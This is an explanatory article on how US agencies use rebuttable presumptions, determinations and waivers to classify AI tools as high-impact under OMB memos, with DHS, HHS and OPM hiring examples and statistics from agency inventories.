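# Rebuttable presumptions and self-granted waivers in AI risk rules

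## What are a rebuttable presumption and a waiver, and who decides them?

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats something as true until someone shows otherwise. Rules on artificial intelligence use it to identify high-risk uses. A public body lists kinds of use, such as identifying criminal suspects or screening job applicants, and every use on the list counts as high-risk unless someone shows that a particular one is not. High-risk uses carry extra duties, such as testing and monitoring. Many of these rules also allow waivers, which excuse a high-risk use from one of these duties. The organisation that has to follow the rule often decides for itself whether the presumption holds and whether to grant the waiver, an arrangement called self-determination.

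In July 2026, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) changed its entry for a tool listed as the Consular Consolidated Database from high-impact, the federal category for AI uses that need extra safeguards, to "presumed high-impact but determined not". Its immigration officers use the tool to screen visa applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS did not need anyone outside the department to agree to the change. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS reasoned that the tool works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.

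The presumption in this case comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Vought (2025), lists the uses that count as high-impact by default, including biometric identification in law enforcement and risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country. To rebut the presumption is to show that the default is wrong for a particular tool. A determination is the decision to accept the rebuttal and find that the tool does not meet the definition of high-impact, so the extra duties do not apply to it.

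A waiver excuses a tool's user from part of a rule that still applies. Suppose DHS had left the visa tool in the high-impact category but concluded that one safeguard, say a route of appeal for applicants, would block critical work. The department's Chief AI Officer (CAIO), the official who oversees its AI use, could then waive that safeguard alone. The tool would still be labeled high-impact and still need testing and an impact assessment. The case for a waiver rests on the effects of complying, whereas a determination that the rule does not apply depends on what the tool does. An official therefore can't justify a determination by showing that a safeguard is burdensome. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, reported the two separately, saying that as the department's CAIO he had made 27 determinations and granted no waivers under an earlier OMB memorandum.

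An exemption is written into the rule itself and covers a whole class of cases. OMB, for example, exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the CAIO certifies them. Lawyers do not use the word consistently. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" when Congress's permission is express and "exemption" when it is implied.

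A second face-matching tool at DHS, Mobile Fortify, shows how much depends on the high-impact label. Immigration agents use this phone app to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS kept it in the high-impact category, so the department's public list of AI uses had to show the status of each safeguard. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still working on the app's impact assessment and had set up neither a fail-safe nor an appeal process. OMB gave agencies until April to finish such work or switch the tool off. The visa tool faces no such deadline because of its determination.

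### What a presumption does

In 1983, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit stated a general rule for presumptions, which *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) quotes. Anyone who knows that p is true must act as if q is also true, until they find good enough grounds to think q is false. She called the last part the rebuttal clause. For the visa tool, p is the fact that its use is on OMB's list, which anyone can check by reading the list. The presumed fact, q, is that the tool is high-impact, and checking that requires knowing how officers use its results. The presumption lets everyone skip this harder inquiry until someone has a reason to begin it.

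So p need not be strong evidence for q. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes the presumptions that courts use as practical instructions for how a decision-maker should proceed until somebody meets a burden of evidence. The weaker burden, of producing evidence, requires a party to bring forward enough to put q in doubt, while the stronger burden, of persuasion, requires the party to convince the decision-maker that q is false.

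Some presumptions in American courts shift only the burden of producing evidence, while others shift the burden of persuasion. Federal civil cases use the first kind under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, so the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start. Idaho does the same under the Idaho Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, which requires the party opposing the presumption to produce enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. If the party falls short, the court must treat that fact as proved. Hawaii has both kinds of presumption, according to LegalFix's text of *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings*.

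The choice matters most in close cases. If a rejected visa applicant could sue DHS over the facial recognition tool, a judge might have to decide whether the tool is high-impact. Under the weaker burden, DHS could probably meet its burden with a supervisor's statement that officers read every file themselves and that a face match only calls up records. The applicant would then have to persuade the judge that the tool is high-impact, although DHS holds nearly all the evidence about how officers use it. Under the stronger burden, DHS would have to persuade the judge that the tool is not high-impact, and if the evidence were evenly balanced, the tool would stay high-impact. OMB requires written documentation for a determination but sets neither burden.

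Both burdens require a second person to judge whether the evidence is sufficient or convincing. Ullmann-Margalit addressed her rule to a "rule subject", the person who must decide how to proceed. In a courtroom, that person is a judge or juror with nothing to gain from either answer. In the visa case it is DHS, which also has to carry out the safeguards if the presumption stands, so the burden of persuasion leaves DHS with no one else to persuade. The presumption also works less well as a tie-breaker. It is supposed to settle close cases in favour of caution, but only DHS, which would rather avoid the safeguards, knows whether a case was close.

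Legal writers usually treat that combination of roles as a defect. Epstein (2011) argues in *Government by Waiver* that the rule of law requires neutral judges for all disputes, including those between the state and private parties. The recommendation on recusal in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) rests on a similar idea, that parties should have an impartial decision-maker. Both concern disputes, though, and an agency that sorts its own software into categories is acting more like a taxpayer classifying their own expenses than a judge trying a case.

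The presumption still has some effect under self-determination. If nobody acts, the tool stays high-impact, so an official who wants it out of the category has to act and give a reason, which an auditor or a successor may later read. An organisation can also involve its own staff from outside the team that runs the tool. At DHS in 2024, Hysen wrote, each component's senior AI official made a first assessment with lawyers and subject experts. The department's information, privacy and civil rights offices then reviewed it before the CAIO decided. This is still self-determination because those offices all belong to DHS, but a privacy officer has less reason to want the tool out of the category than the team that runs it.

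### Little waivers and big ones

A waiver makes conduct that would otherwise violate a rule lawful for as long as the waiver lasts. The law professors Barron and Rakoff (2013) distinguish this from nonenforcement in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, writing that "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." A regulator that declines to prosecute a violation leaves the duty in force and may prosecute later.

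Barron and Rakoff place waiver powers on a scale from "little" to "big". As an example of a little waiver, the Secretary of Agriculture may lift the inspection requirement for grain exports in an emergency, or whenever doing so would not harm the law's purposes. A big waiver lets an agency set aside a statute's central provisions. Their leading example is the No Child Left Behind Act, where the Department of Education set out to use its waiver power to replace the central conditions for school funding. They also imagine a "biggest waiver", though they knew of no statute that grants one. It would let an agency set aside any part of the statute, and other laws too, without an application and without having to find any particular facts.

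They nonetheless defend big waiver, arguing that legislators who know an agency can relax a rule will be willing to write a specific one, which gives everyone a baseline for measuring any departure. They concede that legislators can also take credit for a strict rule they never expect to take effect.

In many of their examples, an agency excuses somebody else, such as a state or a school district. A few are closer to the AI cases and show that self-granted waivers predate AI policy. For example, Congress allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive any statute in the course of building a fence on the Mexican border, which let the Secretary excuse the department's own project.

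OMB's waiver for high-impact AI is near the little end of the scale. It covers one application at a time, and the CAIO must first find in writing that a safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. DHS has since given itself a broader waiver power. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the DHS CAIO waive any requirement in the directive, even its prohibitions on certain uses. The waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so it is much narrower than Barron and Rakoff's extreme.

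### Why the rules have exits at all

A list of dangerous uses has to describe them in general terms, so most lists cover some harmless cases and leave out some harmful ones. Lawyers call the first problem over-inclusiveness and the second under-inclusiveness.

Hysen gives a clear example of over-inclusion. People who apply online for a US work permit upload a photograph, and an AI model checks whether it is good enough to print on the card. If it is not, the applicant gets an alert and can either send a better photograph or ignore the alert. The model does not affect the permit decision. Yet the check fell within a listed category because it involved biometrics and access to immigration services. Without a way to exempt it, DHS would have had to apply the same safeguards to this photo check as to software that forecasts crime.

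OMB's list may be under-inclusive. Its definition of high-impact AI covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions about access to education, but no entry on the list mentions education. A model that decided who got into a school run by a federal agency would therefore meet the definition without clearly triggering the presumption, though a lawyer might fit it under the entry on critical federal services. Vought allows for such gaps, since the list is not exhaustive and the definition controls.

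Publishing only a definition would avoid the problem, but then no use would count as high-impact until somebody had studied it. A list with no exceptions would be easy to apply but would waste effort on photo checks. The presumption is a compromise in which the list sets the default and the definition determines the final answer. Exceptions are also useful in emergencies and in cases that rule-makers can't foresee. Barron and Rakoff point out that Congress could hardly specify every case in which protecting an endangered species would harm national security, so it left the exceptional case to officials.

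Determinations and waivers, however, only help when the rules cover too much. A harmful use that the list has missed stays outside the rules until someone brings it in, and the organisation that runs it has little reason to volunteer. DHS did so in the same July update, when it moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine up to high-impact, but this was the only change in that direction that FedScoop found. Determinations and waivers can also hide a bad rule. When an agency keeps granting similar waivers, ACUS advises it to consider rewriting the requirement instead. ACUS also warns that excusing some parties and not others can be biased, or appear to be.

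### Five features of an exit

Exits differ in who decides, by what test, with what record, how publicly and for how long.

The person who decides may be the tool's manager, a senior official elsewhere in the organisation, or an outside regulator. Critics of the new DHS directive first objected to who makes this decision. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Wilkinson that the CAIO can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices.

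The test is the question the decider has to answer. For a US determination, the question is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects, so the answer depends on how strictly "principal" is read. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called this "a pretty high definitional bar" in comments to FedScoop. The higher the bar for counting as high-impact, the easier it is to rebut the presumption. A loose test is also more harmful when organizations judge their own systems than in court, where an opponent can argue for a stricter reading.

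A record is a written reason together with the evidence behind it. DHS gave a reason for reclassifying the visa tool. In the same update, it also moved another tool, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, out of the high-impact category, but it gave no reason and erased that tool's risk-management entries.

An agency can explain a waiver thoroughly in a memo without making the memo public. ACUS recommends that agencies publish written explanations of individual waivers where law and privacy allow, and that they consider asking for public comment before granting waivers.

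How long a determination or waiver lasts matters because AI tools change after someone has classified them. Hysen decided that the AI in the border surveillance towers was not high-risk because it only distinguished people from other objects and agents reviewed every alert, but added that the answer would change if the model began to predict whether a person belonged to a smuggling group. A software update could add that capability. Under OMB's memorandum, a CAIO must recertify each waiver every year. A determination has no expiry date, but the CAIO may reopen it at any time.

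### Three settings

US federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists the uses that are presumed to be high-impact. Each agency decides whether its own uses are high-impact, and its Chief AI Officer (CAIO) can waive the safeguards.

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) may conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk.

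AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. Each developer writes its own framework, judges whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, and can change the framework.

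## How can a US agency take an AI use off the high-impact list?

An official at a US agency can take a listed AI use out of the high-impact category by writing down why it does not meet the definition and sending the document to the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does not require anyone to approve it. The procedure comes from memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025 to replace a stricter one from the year before. Most of these decisions will depend on how the official interprets the phrase "principal basis", which OMB uses in both the definition of high-impact AI and the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

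### The definition and the list

Under Vought's definition, an AI use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six interests: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including classified information.

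OMB does not define "principal basis". Its memo uses "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", which suggests that a decision can have several, so an AI score and an interviewer's notes might both count. "Principal" must still exclude some bases, but the memo contains no worked example or measure of how much weight an output may carry before it counts as a principal basis.

The list that follows has fifteen categories. Five concern things that can physically injure people: critical infrastructure such as traffic control, moving robots and vehicles, weapons, hazardous chemicals, and the design of structures that would be dangerous if they failed. Others cover medical diagnosis and treatment, entry to government buildings, export controls, limits on protected speech, biometric identification in public places, and decisions about benefits. The law enforcement category includes about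 a dozen uses, from forecasting crime to reconstructing faces from DNA. The list also includes hiring and managing federal staff, and translation when the answers are legally binding or directly inform an agency's decision.

An unlisted use can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must document that conclusion, but need not do so for an unlisted use.

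### The note to the Chief AI Officer

Vought tells reviewers to look at the AI's specific output and its potential risks. If an "appropriate agency official" then decides that a listed use does not meet the definition, that official must send the CAIO written documentation. The memo does not require a risk assessment or a test result, and does not specify who counts as appropriate. Vought also tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept AI risks, and encourages them to pick people accountable for the programme's results. The manager who runs a tool may therefore also decide that it needs no extra safeguards. A waiver, by contrast, must come from the CAIO personally.

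Some agencies have added firmer procedures of their own to this process. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares four agencies' plans for following the memo. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, has an AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. The Department of Labor uses an assessment form that assigns each use a risk category, though the form does not appear to be public. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency that supervises people on parole and probation in Washington, was still working out its procedure. Langevin expects the quality of these decisions to depend more on each agency's staff and money than on the risks of its AI.

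After receiving the note, the CAIO must keep a central record of determinations and provide them to OMB on request. The memo is inconsistent about when OMB should receive them. Its closing table of deadlines lists a duty to report determinations directly to OMB every year and within 30 days of significant modifications, but the paragraph the table cites covers only waivers. An agency could reasonably follow either reporting rule.

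The CAIO can reopen a determination at any time, which is a real check if the CAIO reads the notes critically, but OMB sets no schedule for reading them. The CAIO is best placed to overturn a determination but is also supposed to promote AI adoption across the agency, which is some reason to leave it alone.

Finally, each agency must publish a summary of every determination with its justification, or state publicly that it has made no determinations. The first summaries were due in April 2026. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all of these steps, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems. People affected by a determination can read the summary, but Vought notes that the memo creates no rights for the public, so they cannot use it to challenge the determination.

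### Does the presumption ever arise?

Vought applies the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in one of the fifteen categories. Read literally, an official must decide whether the output is a principal basis before the presumption can apply. That question is already half of the definition of high-impact AI, and usually the half in dispute. An official who thinks the output is not a principal basis could list the use as not high-impact, and would not have to send the CAIO a note or publish a summary.

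On this reading, the presumption would still have a small effect. Once an official accepted that an output was a principal basis for, say, a hiring decision, the official would presume from the list that the decision's effect was significant enough, unless there was a reason to think otherwise. But the presumption would no longer postpone the harder inquiry, since an official would have to work out how officers use the results before it could apply.

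The list can also be read as a set of subjects. Any AI used to identify criminal suspects would then fall under the presumption, and the official would have to rebut it by showing that the output is not a principal basis. The rest of the memo mostly supports this reading. In the passage on determinations, Vought writes that uses in these categories are "automatically presumed" to be high-impact. He adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category and still not meet the definition, because its output is not a principal basis. The footnote would make little sense if AI output had to be a principal basis for the use to be in the category.

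Agencies have also acted as if the list works by subject. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a tool called ACF Horizons to pull data about separated families from scanned notices. According to FedScoop, the department listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, reasoning that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Under the literal reading, the tool would not have been presumed high-impact at all. The government-wide inventory has a label for such cases, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counted 110 of them in the 2025 edition.

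So the reading by subject is better, but the memo is drafted loosely enough that the literal reading is still possible. (In the same passage, Vought refers readers to the definition "in Section 6", which is the list itself; the definition is in Section 5.) An agency that takes the literal reading also leaves no record of doing so. Its inventory marks the tool "not high-impact", the same entry it would use for a tool that never came close to matching anything on the list.

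The memo also limits how far an official can rely on "principal basis". It states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an official cannot argue that the AI doesn't matter simply because a person signs every decision. The official can still claim that the person in a particular process weighs the evidence independently and that the AI output is therefore a minor input. Most of the determinations described so far rely on some version of this claim.

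The other statement comes in a section on how risk arises, where Vought writes that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, and also when the people involved do not know how far it influenced them. OMB therefore accepts that a tool that only informs an officer can cause discriminatory or unsafe outcomes, but under the definition an agency has to apply the minimum practices (OMB's term for the required safeguards) only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. An official could quote the section on risk to dispute a colleague's determination, but the section does not change the test.

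### The wider test of 2024

OMB's earlier memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), had two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, whose definitions already used the phrase "principal basis". But the presumption had a lower threshold than the definitions did, covering any AI that an agency used, or expected to use, "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity.

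As a result, some uses fall between the two tests. Suppose a benefits office has a model that flags some claims as possible fraud, and clerks investigate those claims much more closely. The flag clearly influences who loses benefits, though a clerk's own findings might be the principal basis for each decision. Under the 2024 wording, the model fell under the presumption, and the CAIO could conclude that it did not meet the definition only through the formal procedure. Under the 2025 wording, read literally, the office can skip that procedure because the flag is not a principal basis.

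An agency might reach the same decision in both years, since both definitions rest on the same phrase, but the new wording can remove the record of how it decided. OMB also made the procedure less demanding for uses that do fall under the presumption.

| | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| When the presumption applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity | AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
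| Who decides | The CAIO, who may not delegate the decision | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the CAIO |
| Supporting work | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with justification and evidence | On request, though a table in the memo lists a yearly report |
| Later review | Yearly certification, and reassessment after significant changes | At the CAIO's discretion |
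| Publication | Summary and justification of each determination | Summary and justification of each determination |

The 2025 list is also shorter than the two lists in the 2024 memo, which had 28 entries with some overlap. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that OMB dropped election infrastructure and a wide range of education uses, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. The 2025 list also omits earlier entries for AI that detects emotions or deception, imitates a person's voice without consent, or makes recommendations about child custody. These uses can still be high-impact, but an official who thinks otherwise no longer has to explain why.

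The 2025 memo is broader than the 2024 memo in at least one respect. The old definition of rights-impacting AI covered only decisions about a specific individual or entity, and the new definition has no such limit. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the two memos cover largely the same AI, and they find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so she is partly judging how much of her own work survived, although she and Selbst also sharply criticize the new memo's weaker protections against discrimination.

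It is hard to tell whether OMB meant to change the threshold. Friedler and Selbst note that the new memo is about a third shorter (9,700 words, down from 14,700), and that it is often unclear whether a cut reflects a change in policy or was made to save words. The drafters could have replaced "control or significantly influence" with the definition's own phrase just to tidy the text when they merged two lists under one heading. The move from the CAIO to a lower official looks more deliberate, because it matches Vought's general instruction to push risk decisions down the hierarchy. Langevin links the wider discretion to the administration's wish to speed up AI adoption.

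There is a good practical case for leaving these decisions to agencies. Friedler and Selbst observe that agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, far too many for OMB's one technical office to oversee, and that doctors at a health agency understand a medical model better than budget officials do. This explains why agencies make the decision themselves, as they already did in 2024, but it is a weaker reason for ending the automatic report to OMB. If the 110 entries in the 2025 inventory are a fair guide, OMB would have received at most a few reports each week and could have read a sample.

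### What agencies have to publish

The publication requirement is the only part of the 2024 procedure that remains formally unchanged. Vought promised detailed instructions for summarizing both determinations and waivers, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* covers only waivers. The CAIO fills in a form for OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to post a summary of each waiver and its justification on their websites. An agency that withholds a use from its public inventory must still say how many uses have waivers and how many safeguards it has waived for each.

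The guidance has no such form, deadline or fallback count for determinations. Neither its table of actions nor its list of inventory fields includes them. In the inventory, an agency answers a multiple-choice question on whether the use is high-impact, but there is no field for the reason. An agency could therefore complete every task in the guidance without publishing a determination, though it would still violate the memo if it published no summaries.

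Some agencies have given reasons anyway, as the ACF Horizons entry shows, but without a common form those reasons can be as brief as the agency likes. The ACF Horizons reason, as FedScoop quotes it, consists of a short description of the tool and the wording of OMB's definition. To check the claim that an output is not a principal basis for a decision, a reader needs to know what the officer sees, what else is in the file and how often the officer departs from the AI's output.

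Once an official determines that a use is not high-impact, the agency also does not have to answer nine further questions in its entry. OMB requires those answers for each deployed high-impact use, including whether the agency has tested it, completed an impact assessment and set up an appeal process. A high-impact use always needs its own entry, but agencies can report common commercial uses of AI collectively, so some tools may lose their separate entry after a determination. OMB's examples of these common uses include generating first drafts of documents and summarising long reports.

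This guidance still uses the older threshold in one place. Agencies can normally leave research projects out of the inventory, but not if they are using the AI "to control or significantly influence a decision or outcome about individuals". OMB evidently still considers that a workable test of which AI the public should hear about.

### A worked example: hiring

Suppose an agency receives 300 applications for an accounting post. It wants a tool that reads each résumé, finds the passages relevant to the minimum qualifications, and writes a short summary of whether the applicant seems to qualify. A human resources officer then decides who advances to the next round. OMB's high-impact list covers federal hiring and specifically mentions "pre-employment screening", so the tool seems clearly high-impact.

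The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, generally disagrees. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM assesses whether each common use of AI in hiring falls under the presumption and whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent the memo to all agencies in August. OPM consulted OMB on it, but the conclusions are OPM's own, and each agency still makes its own determination.

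OPM presumes that an AI use is high-impact if its subject is on the list. It applies the presumption to résumé screening because the output "may serve" as a principal basis for a decision, and only then asks whether it does. OPM notes in a footnote that, on a careful reading, some hiring uses fall outside the presumption. It still asks agencies to document their conclusion to the CAIO, so an agency that follows its advice would leave a record.

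OPM says the résumé tool's summary is generally not a principal basis for the decision if the officer reads the underlying application, compares it with the job's requirements and decides from that comparison. Human oversight alone does not take a use out of the definition, according to OPM, but "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification". For example, an officer who rejects an applicant for lacking an accounting degree can point to the application, so the reason would stand without the summary.

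In OPM's view, an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and the agency must apply the minimum practices, if officers merely approve the output or give written reasons that only repeat the AI's. OPM calls its test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should look at what actually justifies the decision and disregard the nominal sign-off.

The responsible official could apply this reasoning to the accounting post by filling in OPM's model text, which has blanks for the name of the tool, the type of hiring, and the workflow facts that show why the output is not a principal basis. The official ticks a box marked "Is not high-impact AI", adds a "concise explanation" and sends the document to the CAIO. The text goes beyond OMB's requirements by committing the agency to revisit the determination if the tool or the workflow changes materially, or if an audit shows that the review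 is not working as described.

#### How far the argument reaches

OPM applies the same reasoning to drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer and analysing past hiring rounds. These are easier cases. A draft announcement affects nobody until an official adopts it, and an analysis of completed hiring rounds does not determine the outcome for any current applicant.

OPM also considers AI that scores and ranks candidates to be typically outside the high-impact definition, provided that each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and that an official can review how the AI arrived at it. If nobody can trace the score, OPM treats the use as high-impact. The official may do the review "in summary form", which is a much looser check than reading the whole application. An official who certifies a ranked list after reading these summaries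 has checked the method, but may have formed no view of the candidates apart from the ranking.

The argument about justification has a weakness even for the simpler résumé tool, because OPM asks what justifies a decision, and a bad tool can cause a decision without being cited as its justification. An officer who has just read in a summary that applicant 212 lacks the required experience will probably read that résumé differently, and can then easily cite the résumé as the reason for rejection. The summary could therefore decide the case even when the hiring file is in perfect order. OMB's 2024 memo calls the officer's tendency automation bias, which it defines as an inordinate preference for an automated system's suggestions together with a failure to look for contrary information.

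OPM seems aware of the problem, because it adds that the officer should be someone who would reach the same result from the source documents. If that held for all 300 applicants, the AI would have saved time without changing any outcome. But an agency can only find out by having officers judge some applications without the summaries and comparing the results, which OPM does not ask for. It asks for sampling and quality checks of the AI's accuracy "sufficient to support the official's reliance" on it. Those checks are sensible, but "reliance" is hard to reconcile with an official who reviews everything independently.

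Reading 300 full applications also takes most of the time that the agency hoped to save by using the tool. The more time the tool saves, the less likely it is that officers are doing the independent review on which the determination depends. The agency also makes that determination before the reviews happen. OPM's model text describes the workflow as designed, and nobody can yet know how closely officers will read the later applications in a large pile.

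#### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were applying the high-impact label too readily. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post accompanying the memo, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, complains that agencies were "overly cautious" and assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr attributes this to incentives. A human resources employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. Meanwhile, applicants wait or take other jobs. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

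Critics of letting agencies make their own determinations tend to overlook that agencies do not always choose the lighter category. Officials who would have to defend a determination that a use is not high-impact, but would gain nothing from it, may keep the high-impact label to be safe. OMB's safeguards then apply to tools that hardly need them. Starr gives the example of a tool that only highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, for which a full impact assessment seems excessive.

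But OPM has its own stake in the answer, because it runs USAJOBS, the federal job application site, and USA Staffing, which agencies use to process applications, and it is adding AI features to both. Neither Starr nor the memo estimates how many days the minimum practices would add to the 87, or addresses whether an agency could do most of that work once for a tool it then uses in thousands of hiring rounds.

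In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that also criticised the new DHS directive, welcomed the clear instructions on how to reach a determination but objected to the threshold. Agencies had often concluded in their inventories that AI which does not directly make a decision is not high-impact, and OPM's reasoning echoed this. Anex-Ries said a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not count as high-impact. For Anex-Ries, the "most striking example" was the support for evaluating applicants, since summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically have a large influence on who gets the job.

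Anex-Ries is in effect asking for the 2024 threshold of significant influence to apply to the final decision as well as to the presumption. OMB has never gone that far, and OPM's reading of the current definition is defensible. The two sides are closer on what the label means, since both point out that an agency may still use a high-impact tool with safeguards.

That agreement weakens OPM's case somewhat. If the label does not stop an agency from using AI, keeping it only requires the agency to follow the minimum practices, and for the résumé tool several of those would test an assumption behind the determination. Monitoring could show whether officers ever disagree with the summaries, and training could teach them to look for what a summary leaves out. OPM's conditions preserve part of this through accuracy checks and existing routes for reconsideration, but they do not replace the impact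 assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool would have to review.

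## How often have US agencies rebutted the presumption, and on what grounds?

US agencies have rebutted the presumption for about one in five of the AI uses it might apply to. In their 2025 inventories, the yearly public lists of their AI uses, they labelled 445 uses high-impact and another 110 "presumed high-impact but determined not". The true rate is probably higher, because agencies can also label a use covered by the presumption simply "not high-impact". Many agencies justified their determinations by saying that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision.

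### The rate at different agencies

OMB combined the inventories into one file in April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, of which 12% are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most of the 3,611 fall outside OMB's list of presumed uses, so the rebuttal rate needs a smaller base. Adding the 110 determinations to the 445 high-impact uses gives a base of 555 and a rebuttal rate of 20%. The same calculation gives much higher rates at the Departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Health and Human Services (HHS).

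| | High-impact | Presumed but determined not | Share determined not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting agencies, 2025 | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| DHS, December 2024 (older definitions) | 39 | 27 | 41% |
| DHS, January 2026 (active uses) | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| HHS, 2025 | 2 | 13 | 87% |

DHS and HHS together made at least 59 of the 110 determinations, although they reported less than a fifth of the government's AI uses. For all other agencies combined, the rate is at most about 12%. The 2026 figures for DHS come from FedScoop's January count, and those for HHS come from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

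The work DHS does explains part of its high rate. Hysen, its chief AI officer in 2024, pointed out that many of its tools fall into listed categories because the department deals with law enforcement, travel and immigration. But the Department of Justice also does a lot of law enforcement, and its rate is at most 31%, since it labelled 114 uses high-impact and made at most 51 of the determinations. Justice may file more of its tools as plain "not high-impact", which would leave them out of this comparison.

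### What the count leaves out

An agency can label a use high-impact even if OMB's list does not cover it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, gave that label to Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which no entry on the list obviously covers. Such uses are included in the 445 even though they carried no presumption to rebut, so they make the rebuttal rate look lower than it is.

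Filing a listed use as "not high-impact" has the same effect as rebutting the presumption. HHS, for example, plans to use generative AI to read the essays of health-care scholarship applicants and "do the first cut at scoring". In 2024 it flagged this tool as affecting rights or safety. FedScoop found that in 2025 HHS did not even list the tool as presumed high-impact. HHS may have had a technical reason, since education appears in OMB's definition of high-impact but not on its list of presumed high-impact uses, but software that scores applicants first clearly has some influence on who gets a scholarship.

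Other uses are missing from the public inventories, and it is not known how many of them would be high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Department of Commerce left the high-impact category out of its inventory. FedScoop reported that the FBI's top AI official counted 139 approved uses, more than double the number in the bureau's public inventory. An inspector general's audit found 66 uses that DHS had kept off its public list without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

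The inventories used to be worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 20 early inventories for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

### The comparison with 2024

In 2024, the labels equivalent to "high-impact" were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies applied one or both to 351 uses that year, or 16.5% of the total, compared with 12.3% labeled high-impact in 2025.

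Other sources give lower figures for 2024 because they rely on an early count. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, with 227 of those uses flagged. Justice, Education and Transportation had not yet published their inventories, as Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* noted at the time. Those three and the National Credit Union Administration then added 376 uses. By January 23, 2025, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses, with 351 flagged.

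Federal AI uses grew by 69% in a year when measured from the complete total, but GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported growth of 105% because it started from an early count of 1,757. The early count also makes the flagged share look stable, at 13% in December 2024, as reported in the government summary *AI in Action*, and 12% a year later. That count left out 124 flagged uses, all from the Justice Department, which had flagged more than half of its AI uses.

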